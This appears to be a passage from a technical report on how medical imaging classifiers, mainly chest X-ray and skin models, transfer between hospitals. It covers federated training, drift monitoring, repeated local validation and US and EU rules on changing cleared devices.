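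The network a hospital starts from matters as much as the number of labels. Google Research describes networks, pretrained on 821,544 chest X-rays from India and the US, that others can adapt to new tasks such as detecting tuberculosis. On most of the ten tasks tested, these networks needed fewer labels than networks pretrained on non-medical images. The largest reduction was 688-fold, which a hospital should not expect for its own task.

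The choice of hospital that supplies the labels also matters. In *BenchMD*, Wantlin, Wu and colleagues (2023) trained networks on one hospital's labels and tested them elsewhere without further training. For chest X-rays, they started from a network pretrained on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs, and used labels from MIMIC-CXR. The table gives the mean AUROC over five findings.

| MIMIC-CXR labels used | Tested on MIMIC-CXR | Tested on CheXpert | Tested on VinDr-CXR |
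| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 per finding, whole network | 0.730 | 0.762 | 0.594 |
| 64 per finding, whole network | 0.787 | 0.800 | 0.628 |
| 256 per finding, whole network | 0.790 | 0.812 | 0.632 |
| All, whole network | 0.792 | 0.813 | 0.628 |
| All, last layer only | 0.669 | 0.812 | 0.628 |

Fine-tuning the whole network on all the labels, instead of fitting only the last layer, raised AUROC by 0.123 on MIMIC-CXR but by almost nothing on CheXpert and VinDr-CXR. The extra flexibility seems to have let the network learn features that were useful only in Boston, where the MIMIC-CXR images were taken. Most of the gain from extra labels came between 8 and 64 labels per finding. The team doesn't report how much results varied between repeated runs, so small differences in the table may be due to chance.

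Retraining on labelled images from the target hospital can make a model less accurate at the source hospital. This effect, known as catastrophic forgetting, occurs because a loss calculated only on target images doesn't preserve what the network learned at the source. It doesn't affect a target hospital that has its own copy of the model, but it is a serious problem for a hospital group that wants one model for all its sites. Such a group should test each new version on patients from every site.

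### Adding local images to the original training set

One way to limit forgetting is to train on both hospitals' images together. If a share f of the training images is local, the network minimises

(1 − f) × loss on source images + f × loss on local images

A hospital rarely has enough images to make f large without repeating them. To make up 10% of a training set with 100,000 source images, 163 local images would each have to appear about 68 times, and the network might memorise them. The hospital also seldom has the source images, so the developer has to be willing to retrain the network. The mixture can also create a new shortcut, for instance if the hospital has labelled mainly its sickest patients, so that local images show disease more often than source images.

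Guo and colleagues at Duke University tested mixing images from the target scanner into the training set, where they made up 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% or 50% of the images. They used one prostate MRI collection and two CT collections, and trained each network three times. Mixing made little difference for CT, where networks already worked well across scanners. For MRI, it helped when transferring between scanners in one direction but not the other.

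Guo and colleagues contradict themselves about the MRI result. They write that networks trained on Siemens scans transferred well and gained little from mixing, while those trained on other makes transferred badly and gained more. But in their main experiment, the Siemens networks' AUROC fell from 0.791 to 0.505 on the other scanners, while the other networks' AUROC fell only from 0.692 to 0.657. They may have swapped the two groups of networks in one of the two places. Either way, mixing helped more where transfer had been poor, so a hospital should measure the drop before paying for retraining.

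The mixing experiment did not include chest X-rays. The average drop in performance for X-rays was between those for CT and MRI, so mixing would probably help, but the experiment does not show how many images it would take. An easier alternative, adding random noise to the training images, never helped on the new scanner and reduced performance on the original one.

### Training for hospitals nobody has seen

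A developer who plans to sell a classifier widely can't collect labels from every buyer in advance. The simplest approach is to pool labelled images from several hospitals and train one network on all of them, which machine-learning papers call empirical risk minimisation, or ERM. More elaborate methods try to make the network rely only on features that work at every training hospital. *Causal Balancing for Domain Generalization* (2022) describes three of the main ones:

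- Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for features for which the same last layer is the best choice at every training hospital.
- GroupDRO gives more weight to the hospitals where the network currently makes the largest errors.
- CORAL makes the features of the training hospitals match, as Deep CORAL does for source and target images.

IRM's aim is hard to achieve when prevalence differs between hospitals. Even if diseased and healthy images look the same everywhere, the best constant b depends on how common the disease is, so no single last layer is best at every hospital.

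*An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) compared these methods with plain pooling on chest X-rays. In separate experiments on eight findings and on pneumonia alone, the researchers trained models on MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert and tested them on PadChest. The table gives the AUROC on PadChest, with the standard deviation over five repetitions.

| Training | Eight findings | Pneumonia alone |
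| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain pooling | 0.862 ± 0.007 | 0.718 ± 0.053 |
| IRM | 0.857 ± 0.019 | 0.711 ± 0.076 |
| GroupDRO | 0.856 ± 0.004 | 0.725 ± 0.048 |
| CORAL | 0.855 ± 0.010 | 0.756 ± 0.007 |
| On PadChest itself | 0.894 ± 0.006 | 0.841 ± 0.022 |

No method beat pooling consistently. CORAL's lead for pneumonia is smaller than the spread between the pooled runs, and two other methods scored only 0.794 and 0.803 on the eight findings. None performed nearly as well as a network trained on the target hospital's own labels.

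The special methods should do best when there is a strong shortcut to avoid, so the researchers created one. They removed images until pneumonia was much more common in men than in women at the training hospitals (20% against 2% in MIMIC-CXR) but equally common in both sexes in PadChest. The AUROC of the pooled network fell to 0.640. The seven special methods scored between 0.571 and 0.653, so they did not avoid the shortcut either. In a separate experiment on intensive care records, the special methods beat pooling only when the shortcut was extreme, and even then they performed poorly.

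Other benchmarks mostly found the same. *WILDS* (2020) found that CORAL, IRM and GroupDRO generally did no better than pooling on a range of real-world shifts, and *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) lists several later studies with the same result. *Domain Generalization using Causal Matching* (2020) created a shortcut by moving chest X-rays up or down according to the diagnosis. The accuracy of plain pooling fell from about 80% to 55.1% on RSNA images, and the best special method scored about 8 points higher. On CheXpert, methods of that kind did not help and others did best, so a developer could not have known in advance which method to choose.

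New methods often beat pooling in the papers that introduce them. *HypCBC* (Di Salvo, Doerrich and colleagues, 2026) places image features in a curved space instead of a flat one. On skin photographs, its average AUROC was 0.843, against 0.807 for pooling and between 0.785 and 0.804 for IRM, GroupDRO and CORAL. But that test used groups of skin tones within one collection in place of hospitals, and about 22% of the collection's labels are wrong. On tissue slides from a hospital absent from training, the new method and pooling both scored 0.983.

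### When images cannot leave the hospital

Privacy rules often prevent hospitals from pooling their images. In federated training, the images stay where they are and only the weights travel. The usual method, federated averaging, works in rounds. A central server sends the current weights to each hospital, which trains on its own images for a while and sends the new weights back. The server then combines them:

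new weights = Σ (nₖ / n) × weights from hospital k

where nₖ is the number of training images at hospital k and n is the total. The server sends out the result and the next round begins. Every hospital needs its own labels and enough computing power to train.

Tayebi Arasteh, Kuhl and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing domain generalization in the AI-based analysis of chest radiographs*, trained networks in this way on five collections. To test transfer, they left out one collection at a time and trained on 15,000 images from each of the other four. They compared these networks with ones trained on 60,000 images from a single collection, or 15,000 for the smaller VinDr-CXR. The table shows the mean AUROC at the left-out hospital for one network design.

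| Left-out collection | Worst single-collection network | Best single-collection network | Four collections, federated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VinDr-CXR | 0.846 | 0.869 | 0.870 |
| NIH | 0.642 | 0.740 | 0.739 |
| CheXpert | 0.675 | 0.765 | 0.745 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.712 | 0.769 | 0.766 |
| PadChest | 0.758 | 0.824 | 0.828 |

Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues conclude that diverse training data improves transfer. The federated networks beat most of the single-collection ones but were no better than the best one in each row. With federated training, a developer doesn't have to guess which hospital would make the best source. The worst scores exaggerate the risk of guessing wrong, because four of the five came from the small VinDr-CXR collection.

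Some participating hospitals gained more than others. With all the available images, AUROC rose from 0.887 to 0.944 on VinDr-CXR but hardly changed on CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, the two largest collections. For some findings it fell, from 0.809 to 0.788 for an enlarged heart on MIMIC-CXR and from 0.764 to 0.738 for pneumonia on CheXpert. A large hospital may therefore have little reason to take part unless it also cares about performance elsewhere.

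That study did not compare federated training with pooling the images. Haggenmüller, Schmitt and colleagues (2024) made this comparison in *Federated Learning for Decentralized Artificial Intelligence in Melanoma Diagnostics*, using tissue slides from six German hospitals. They trained on slides from five of the hospitals and also tried a third approach, which averages the predictions of models trained separately by each hospital.

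| | AUROC at the five training hospitals | AUROC at the sixth hospital |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pooled images | 0.902 | 0.905 |
| Federated training | 0.858 | 0.913 |
| Average of five separate models | 0.887 | 0.923 |

The team reports that the differences are statistically significant, but at the sixth hospital, each model's 95% confidence interval includes the other two models' scores, so their ranking there could easily be due to chance. The simplest option, averaging separate models, was at least competitive.

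Results for other kinds of image are also mixed. In *MORPHFED* (2026), a federated blood-cell classifier reached a balanced accuracy of 67% at an unseen hospital in Barcelona, compared with 64% for one trained on pooled data. *Cyst-X* (2025), a study of pancreatic cysts on MRI, left out one centre at a time. Federated and pooled training ranked patients about equally well within each centre. When patients from all the centres were combined, federated training had an AUROC 3 to 15 percentage points lower, because its scores were on different scales at different centres. At a fixed threshold of 0.5 on one type of scan, sensitivity was 56% with pooling and 19%, 25% or 62% with federated training, depending on the settings. Recalibration removed much of the gap, so hospitals that train together still need to check their own thresholds.

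### Do broadly pretrained models travel better?

Foundation models learn from large and varied collections, so they may depend less on the practices of one hospital. The comparison by Kunwor and colleagues supports this for skin images. On unfamiliar conditions, all three broadly pretrained networks lost less accuracy than the one trained on skin cancer, even DINOv3, which had no dermatology-specific training. The team argues that training to separate melanomas from moles discards details that don't help with that task but are essential for telling eczema from a fungal infection. This is plausible, but the cancer network also differed from the others in design, training method and amount of training data.

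In chest X-rays, the clearest example is the tuberculosis study by Akhtar and colleagues, where MedSigLIP did far better on the external collections than the network trained on TBX11K. A foundation model can rank images well and still give unreliable probabilities. Pedersen and colleagues found that classifiers built on MedCLIP were overconfident on both NIH and PadChest images. Calibration was worst for collapsed lung in PadChest, where very few images were positive for it, and best for enlarged heart, which had the most positive cases.

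*BenchMD* found no kind of pretraining that was best for every type of image. Networks pretrained on everyday photographs usually did best on chest X-rays. On skin images, the best network had been pretrained to fill in hidden parts of the Barcelona images. After fine-tuning on all the Barcelona labels, it scored 0.794 on the Brazilian phone photographs in PAD-UFES-20, compared with 0.660 for the network pretrained on everyday photographs. These skin results need caution, because a network with no pretraining scored an implausibly high 0.997 on Barcelona images after training on at most 320 labelled ones. This suggests that the diagnoses could be predicted from something other than the lesions.

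A more general worry is that the test images may have been in the pretraining data. Kunwor and colleagues describe no check for this in the models they compared. Sağlam, Özen and Yanikoglu (2026) did check in *ADAPT*, where they continued the pretraining of general image models on 121,186 unlabelled images from the ISIC archive, then fine-tuned them on labelled skin collections. Before pretraining, they grouped images with nearly identical features and removed every group that contained a validation or test image.

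This removes copies, but it may leave other photographs of the same lesion, taken from a different angle or distance. The team also kept the training images of several test collections, including BCN20000, in the pretraining data, so the model was pretrained on pictures from the Barcelona hospital, though not on the test pictures.

The extra pretraining raised DINOv3's average F1 over eight tests from 0.606 to 0.644, and the team's own method scored 1.2 points higher. PanDerm, a large dermatology foundation model, averaged 0.597, so specialist pretraining doesn't guarantee a better score. DINOv3 gained more on the dermoscopic images of Derm7pt (0.622 to 0.724) than on BCN20000 (0.524 to 0.577), so the gain doesn't seem to come from having seen a collection's training images. But every model was fine-tuned on labels from the collection it was tested on, so these results are evidence about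 adapting to a known hospital, not about moving to a new one.

A hospital can avoid overlap between pretraining and test images by testing a foundation model on its own unpublished images, preferably ones taken after the model's release. It can then fit a last layer on a small labelled set and compare the result with its existing classifier.

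## Monitoring and changing the model in use

Testing a model before installation shows how well it works on that year's images. Afterwards, the hospital buys new machines, manufacturers update their image-processing software, and referral patterns change, for example when a nearby clinic closes. In the X-rays of US veterans described earlier, performance varied more by year than by age or sex. The model's weights stay the same, so monitoring mostly means tracking changes in the hospital's images and patients.

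### What a hospital can watch

| Signal | When it is available | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Image metadata | With the image | A new machine, more AP images, older patients | Anything the file doesn't record |
| Image features | As soon as the model runs | A change in how the images look | Whether the diagnoses are affected |
| Model scores | As soon as the model runs | A change in prevalence, or a scanner that raises or lowers scores | Errors that leave the overall spread of scores unchanged |
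| Outcomes | Days to months later | How often the model is wrong | Patients whom nobody follows up |

Metadata is the easiest signal to monitor, but it is often incomplete. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* simulated changes in a collection of retinal images. The model did considerably worse on images of only adequate quality and on patients who also had other illnesses. Hospitals may not routinely record image quality or other illnesses, so only a test on the images themselves would reveal a change in either.

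The simplest check on the scores is to count how many patients the model flags. Suppose a pneumonia model normally flags 11% of 1,000 X-rays a week. If nothing changes, the weekly share will almost always stay between about 8% and 14% (three standard errors on each side). A share outside that range shows that something has changed, but not what, since either a bad flu season or a new detector could cause it.

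Outcomes are the only direct evidence of errors, but they can also mislead. If a radiologist sees the model's answer before writing the report, and software then extracts the label from that report, the model's accuracy is partly measured against its own answer.

### Running a drift test

A drift test compares recent images with a reference set and raises an alarm if they differ by more than chance would explain. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (Badea, Rotaru and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical test for chest X-rays.

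The researchers compared 200 reference images with 200 new ones. The network turned each image into 1,024 features, which the researchers reduced to 64 numbers by keeping the directions in which the reference images varied most. They then estimated the distance between the two groups using the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which some adaptation methods try to reduce.

An MMD value means little on its own, so the team found out how large it gets by chance. They pooled the 400 images, dealt them at random into two groups of 200 and calculated the MMD again, 999 times in all. If b of these shuffles gave a distance at least as large as the real one,

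p = (1 + b) / (1 + 999)

With three such shuffles, p is 0.004, which would trigger an alarm at the usual limit of 0.05. On unaltered images, the test raised false alarms in one or two of 30 trials for each model, close to the expected 5%.

A hospital that runs this test every week for a year should expect two or three false alarms. A Bonferroni correction for 52 tests lowers the limit to 0.00096, but 999 shuffles can't produce a p-value below 0.001, so the alarm would never go off and the hospital would need several thousand shuffles. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* that monitoring should always come with explicit error rates. They cite a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

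The number of images in the test window affects how soon a test can detect a change. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, raised the share of men in a set of chest X-rays. With 500 images, their test never gave a p-value below 0.1, and with 4,000 it reached 0.05 only after a 40% increase. With 4,000 images, the test detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35 but needed a 30% increase in patients over 65, and the team could not explain the difference. A department that takes 50 X-rays a day would need 80 days to collect 4,000.

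Better features probably help detect shifts sooner. Roschewitz and colleagues used networks trained on images without labels, and detected changes in the sex ratio 85% of the time with 250 images and every time with 1,000. Features from the diagnostic model did worse.

The reference images should come from the hospital itself, from the period in which the model passed its local test. A threshold set on images from elsewhere can cause many false alarms. In *From Augmentation to Synthetic Evidence*, Shahriyar, Sehili and colleagues (2026) built a detector for AI-generated chest X-rays and set its threshold on 3,000 genuine NIH images so that it would wrongly flag 5% of genuine images. At that threshold, it flagged 110 of 2,297 other NIH images (4.8%) but 568 of 957 genuine images from Indiana University's Open-I collection (59.4%).

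Their detector identifies generated images, not drift, but its false-alarm rate, like a drift alarm's, depends on new images resembling those used to set the threshold. Ordinary file compression also lowered its AUROC for distinguishing generated and genuine images from 0.987 to 0.841. Resetting the threshold on local images would restore the false-alarm rate but not the AUROC.

### Telling a prevalence shift from a scanner change

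Since correcting the scores for prevalence can do harm if a new scanner caused the alarm, Roschewitz and colleagues try to separate the two causes without labels, in these steps:

1. Compare the model's scores on new and reference images, with a separate test for each diagnosis. The test, known as Kolmogorov–Smirnov, measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions.
2. Compare the image features with an MMD test, and raise an alarm if any of the tests is significant after a Bonferroni correction.
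3. If there is an alarm, estimate the new prevalence from the scores.
4. Resample the reference images to match it. If the estimate is 35% pneumonia, for example, draw a reference set in which 35% of the images show pneumonia.
5. Compare the features again. If the difference has gone, attribute the alarm to prevalence.
6. If the features still differ, the images have changed. Compare the scores again, too. If they differed before the resampling and no longer do, prevalence has changed as well.

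The method relies on the two kinds of test missing different kinds of shift. The score test detected fewer than 5% of changes in the sex ratio, and the feature tests detected fewer than half of the prevalence shifts. With 500 new images, the whole procedure correctly identified 85% of prevalence shifts and 89% of acquisition shifts, averaged across datasets of chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal images. With 1,000 images, it identified 85% of cases where both prevalence and images had changed.

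These results may be too optimistic for prevalence shifts. The team simulated them by resampling images according to label, which guaranteed that the diseased images looked the same as before. The estimate in the third step also assumes that the images haven't changed. If a new scanner lowers every score, the estimated prevalence will fall. A reference set with fewer diseased patients may then match the new scores well enough for the procedure to report a change in both prevalence and images, when only the scanner has changed. The procedure's good results on real scanner differences suggest that this error isn't common, but it is most likely with the scanners that distort scores most.

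The procedure can't tell a new scanner from a new group of patients, since both change the images. Roschewitz and colleagues suggest adding metadata to help separate the two. For example, if the alarm began the day a new scanner was installed, the cause is fairly clear. No test on unlabelled images can detect a labelling shift.

### Detectable, relevant or harmful

A monitoring test can correctly detect a change in the data that barely affects the classifier's performance. Kore and colleagues studied 239,235 chest X-rays taken before and after COVID-19 arrived, all from Trillium Health Partners, a three-site hospital system in Mississauga, Canada. A test that combined image features with model scores detected the change after some delay, but the classifier's average AUROC over 14 findings hardly moved.

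Kore and colleagues conclude that a hospital needs drift tests as well as performance tracking, though the result could also be read as a false alarm, since the model still worked. Neither reading is certain, because the average AUROC measured only the findings on the model's list and could not have shown how the model handled patients with a new disease. Averages also hide changes in single findings. When the team varied the share of patients from each site, the averaged measures changed by less than 3%, while the F1 scores of individual findings changed more.

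Badea and colleagues tested separately whether a change in the images is detectable, whether it affects a model's outputs, and whether it makes them worse. They took two public networks, one trained on CheXpert and one on MIMIC-CXR, and altered 2,000 NIH images in 30 ways (ten kinds of change, such as brightness, blur, noise and rotation, each at three strengths). An MMD test on the features detected a change in 97% of cases, and an MMD test on the log odds of five findings did so in 52%.

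To show that a feature alarm can be harmless, they then changed the features in a way that could not affect any diagnosis. Adding a vector δ to the features h leaves every output of the last layer as it was if w · δ = 0:

w · (h + δ) + b = w · h + b

Changes to the features that leave the outputs the same are easy to find, because the network has 1,024 features and only 18 outputs. The feature test raised an alarm on all six of these changes, and the log-odds test on none. But the feature test can also miss changes, and it raised no alarm in six attempts when the features moved in a direction outside the 64 numbers it keeps.

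They measured harm mainly by the rise in the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the label (1 or 0). For each monitoring signal, they fitted a simple formula that predicts harm from the signal, using data from one network and nine kinds of change, and tested it on the other network and the tenth kind. The table shows the formula's error divided by the error of guessing the average harm, so a signal is useful only if its value is below 1.

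| Signal | Rise in Brier score | Loss of AUROC | Loss of F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Change in average predicted probability | 0.46 | 1.63 | 1.74 |
| MMD on log odds | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| MMD on image features | 1.11 | 0.57 | 0.61 |

The average probability was the best predictor of harm to the Brier score, and the features were useless for predicting it. For AUROC and F1, the order reversed. This makes sense for AUROC, because a change that raises every score alters the average probability but not the ranking. A hospital therefore has to decide which kind of harm it cares about before it chooses what to monitor. Only the Brier analysis was planned in advance, so the AUROC and F1 results are weaker evidence.

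Both networks also ranked the unaltered images poorly, with AUROCs of 0.733 and 0.714, below the team's own minimum of 0.75. The team kept them but repeated the experiment with two other network designs, which scored 0.765 and 0.772. The harmless feature changes again set off every feature alarm and no log-odds alarm. However, all the image changes were artificial, and blurring an image does not reproduce the full effect of replacing a detector.

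Badea and colleagues recommend that when a monitor detects a change in the features but not in the outputs, staff should check the machines, settings and software but keep the model running. Recalibration, extra human review or a return to an earlier version should require more evidence, from the outputs or from labels. Badea and colleagues also found that these networks give practically constant outputs for seven of the 18 findings they list, including nodule and mass. A hospital should check for such outputs before using them in a monitor.

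### Estimating accuracy without labels

Some methods use only the model's scores to estimate how often it is right. Flühmann, Bissoto and colleagues (2025) compared several of them on chest X-rays in *Label-free estimation of clinically relevant performance metrics under distribution shifts*.

The simplest method of estimating performance without labels assumes that the model is well calibrated. The average score of the flagged patients is then the estimated positive predictive value. For example, suppose a model flags 200 of 1,000 patients with an average score of 0.70, and the other 800 have an average score of 0.05. The estimate is 140 true and 60 false positives among the flagged patients, and 40 missed cases among the rest. The estimated sensitivity is therefore 140/180, or 0.78.

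This method can fail badly when prevalence changes. Every flagged patient scores above the threshold, so the estimated positive predictive value cannot be lower than the threshold. In the earlier example of a model with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.90, the true positive predictive value was 0.10 at a prevalence of 1.2%. With a threshold of 0.50, the method's estimate would be at least 0.50.

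Two other methods use labelled images from the source to correct the confidence. In both, a score of 0.10 counts as 90% confidence that the patient is healthy.

- Average threshold confidence finds the confidence level that the right share of source images exceeds. If the model is 90% accurate at the source, 90% of source images lie above that level. The share of new images above it is the estimated accuracy.
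- Difference of confidences takes the source accuracy and subtracts the fall in average confidence between the source and the new images.

Flühmann and colleagues applied both separately to flagged and unflagged patients, which gives estimates of all four counts (true and false positives and negatives). They trained classifiers for three findings on each of CheXpert, PadChest and the NIH collection, and tested the estimates on all three. The estimated accuracy was wrong by 0.007 on average for new images from the training hospital and by about 0.05 for images from the other hospitals. With an error of 0.05, a fall in accuracy from 0.90 to 0.85 could go unnoticed. Their version of average threshold confidence did best overall.

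Flühmann and colleagues then tried two simulated shifts. In the first, they added white bars mostly to images with fluid around the lungs, so that the model learned the bars as a shortcut. As they made the bars less reliable, the estimated performance fell along with the real performance but stayed too high. In the second, they varied the prevalence from 5% to 95%, and every method failed on some measures. They recommend using these estimates only alongside tests that detect and identify shifts.

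Before a planned change, such as buying a scanner, a hospital could instead try to predict the effect. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026) used an image generator to show what existing X-rays would look like from another scanner or with the patient's sex changed. The change in performance on the generated images had a correlation of 0.93 with the change on real ones, compared with 0.30 for the best of the ordinary image edits. But the rank correlation was only 0.49, so a few large drops may account for much of the 0.93. Changes of sex had smaller effects than changes of scanner, and those effects were harder to predict.

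### Repeated local validation

None of these signals replaces labelled local cases. In a 2023 *Nature Medicine* article, *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced*, Youssef, Pencina and colleagues argue that good results in an external test don't make a model safe everywhere. They propose that each hospital test a model on its own patients before using it and then keep repeating the test. The hospital would start with past cases, then run the model in silent mode, recording its output without showing it to doctors, and compare that output with the final diagnoses.

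*The silent trial* describes a model for reading kidney images that did far worse in silent mode than in development. The team found that the new patients were younger (35 weeks on average, against 61), that more of them had an obstructed right kidney, and that the images looked different even after identical processing. Adding age and kidney side to the model raised AUROC only slightly.

Youssef and colleagues don't say how often to repeat the test, on how many cases, who should act on it, or when to switch the model off. The first two follow from the size of the drop that the hospital wants to catch. Let p₀ be the sensitivity it accepted at installation and p₁ the lower sensitivity it wants to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting the drop and a 5% chance of a false alarm, it needs about

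n = [(1.645 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²

diseased patients. For a model that started at 0.90:

| Sensitivity has fallen to | Diseased patients needed | Images at 10% prevalence | Images at 1% prevalence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.85 | 252 | 2,520 | 25,200 |
| 0.80 | 69 | 690 | 6,900 |
| 0.70 | 20 | 200 | 2,000 |

A department that takes 100 X-rays a day would need a week to collect enough images to notice a fall to 0.80 if 10% of patients have the disease, and ten weeks if 1% do. A check every three months is realistic for a common finding, and it mainly takes experts' time for labelling. For a rare finding, the hospital may have to collect every confirmed case for a year. It should also run an extra check after any change of scanner, software or referral pattern.

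One named person needs the authority to switch the model off, and the hospital should decide in advance when they should use it. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) describes a workable sequence for a platform that runs models inside a hospital. If performance, calibration or the gaps between patient groups cross a set limit, the model goes back to silent mode for a new validation. If that doesn't resolve the problem, the hospital returns to an earlier version. Readers can also give any result a bad rating, which opens a short questionnaire about the reason.

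Moving a model to silent mode is easy, so the hospital needn't wait for proof of harm. Suppose it has set a minimum sensitivity of 0.80, and the model finds 52 of 69 diseased patients, a sensitivity of 0.75. The 95% interval runs from about 0.65 to 0.86, so the true sensitivity might still meet the minimum. The sensible response is to hide the output, collect more cases and then decide. Doctors must be able to work without the model in the meantime, which is a good reason not to plan a rota that depends on it.

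*Towards a framework for evaluating the safety, acceptability and efficacy of AI* (2021) recommends planning how to remove a failing system safely, and following the same plan if technical support ends, for instance because the company has gone out of business. For models that keep learning and that nobody can monitor, it also suggests licences that expire unless someone revalidates the system. Under such a rule, a neglected model, which today usually stays in use, would be switched off.

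### Products in routine use

DERM, made by the British company Skin Analytics, is one of the most widely used skin-cancer products. The company reports that DERM has assessed more than 260,000 patients across the UK. Staff photograph a suspicious lesion, and DERM classifies it as benign or as needing a dermatologist. In the autonomous version, patients with benign results are discharged without a dermatologist looking at the image. In October 2026 the company announced a rollout across the South East region of England's National Health Service, which it called the largest use of autonomous medical AI in the service's history (*NHS England South East roll out AI skin cancer checks*, 2026).

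In *Real-world performance of a CE Class III Artificial Intelligence*, McLauchlan, Jacklin and colleagues report a negative predictive value (the share of all-clears that are correct) of 99.9% for melanoma and 99.5% for all skin cancers, using data from several centres. They estimate that the product could safely prevent nearly nine in ten dermatologist assessments of benign lesions.

A negative predictive value looks high whenever the disease is rare. According to NIHR ARC KSS, a research partnership in south-east England, only about 6% of urgent skin referrals in England turn out to be cancer. A program that cleared everyone would therefore have a negative predictive value of 94%. If DERM clears 70% of the benign lesions (an assumed figure), a value of 99.5% means it misses about one in 18 cancers.

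Skin Analytics also publishes sensitivity, reporting 98% on 5,420 cases of basal cell carcinoma, the most common skin cancer, against a target of 90%. Publishing the target next to the result is good practice, and the number of cases is large enough to leave almost no statistical uncertainty. The weak point is follow-up. When a patient goes home after an all-clear, a missed cancer is counted only if the patient comes back and someone links the two records. Some of the researchers who produced the multi-centre results also work for Skin Analytics.

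NICE's *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies* allows teledermatology services to use DERM for urgent referrals while they collect further evidence. NICE, which advises the health service in England on which treatments and devices to use, will then review the product again.

The Ontario chest X-ray record covers three sites and a pandemic, and it shows how monitoring methods behave on a real stream of patients. Because the classifier was a research model, the record doesn't show how a commercial product affects patient care.

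### Who may change a cleared device

Youssef and colleagues suggest fine-tuning the model on the cases collected in silent mode. A hospital can fine-tune a model it built itself, but usually not one it bought.

In the US, a manufacturer normally needs a new clearance for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, the law has also allowed a manufacturer to include a predetermined change control plan in its application for clearance, describing the changes it expects to make later. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. Under FDA guidance from December 2024, the plan should include a description of the changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their risks and benefits. The changes can differ from one hospital to another, so a plan could include local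 thresholds or local retraining.

The FDA has been slower to settle how to measure performance after clearance. It asked for public comments on this in September 2025, and *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes both the FDA and European bodies as still revising their expectations for drift and real-world monitoring.

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 requires manufacturers to collect and analyse data on their devices throughout their time in use. Anyone else who modifies a device on the market in a way that may affect its compliance takes on the manufacturer's legal duties. A hospital that retrained a commercial classifier would probably fall under this rule. The regulation has an exemption for devices that hospitals make or modify for their own patients, but only under certain conditions, including that no equivalent product on the market meets those patients' needs.

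The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties for high-risk systems, which include most medical devices that use AI and need an outside assessment. Hospitals that use such systems must monitor them and tell the provider about risks. Changes that the provider planned and that were assessed at the start don't trigger a new assessment, much as under the US plans. The Act set 2 August 2027 as the start date for AI in medical devices, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay of up to a year, so the date may have changed.

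Under both systems, a hospital can generally use any threshold setting the manufacturer provides, within the range given in the instructions. Moving the threshold beyond that range, or changing the weights, creates a device that no regulator has assessed. A hospital that wants a local threshold should ask before buying whether it can adjust the threshold itself, whether the manufacturer has an approved change plan, and how much notice of updates it will get. An update needs the same local test as a new product, preferably with the old and new versions running side by side on the same patients.

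The American College of Radiology runs a voluntary programme called ARCH-AI, which recognises departments that keep an inventory of their AI tools, test them locally before use and monitor them afterwards. The college's Assess-AI registry collects results from participating sites, so a department can compare its figures with those of others. If a department's agreement rate falls while other users of the same product see no change, it has good reason to suspect a change in its own machines or patients.
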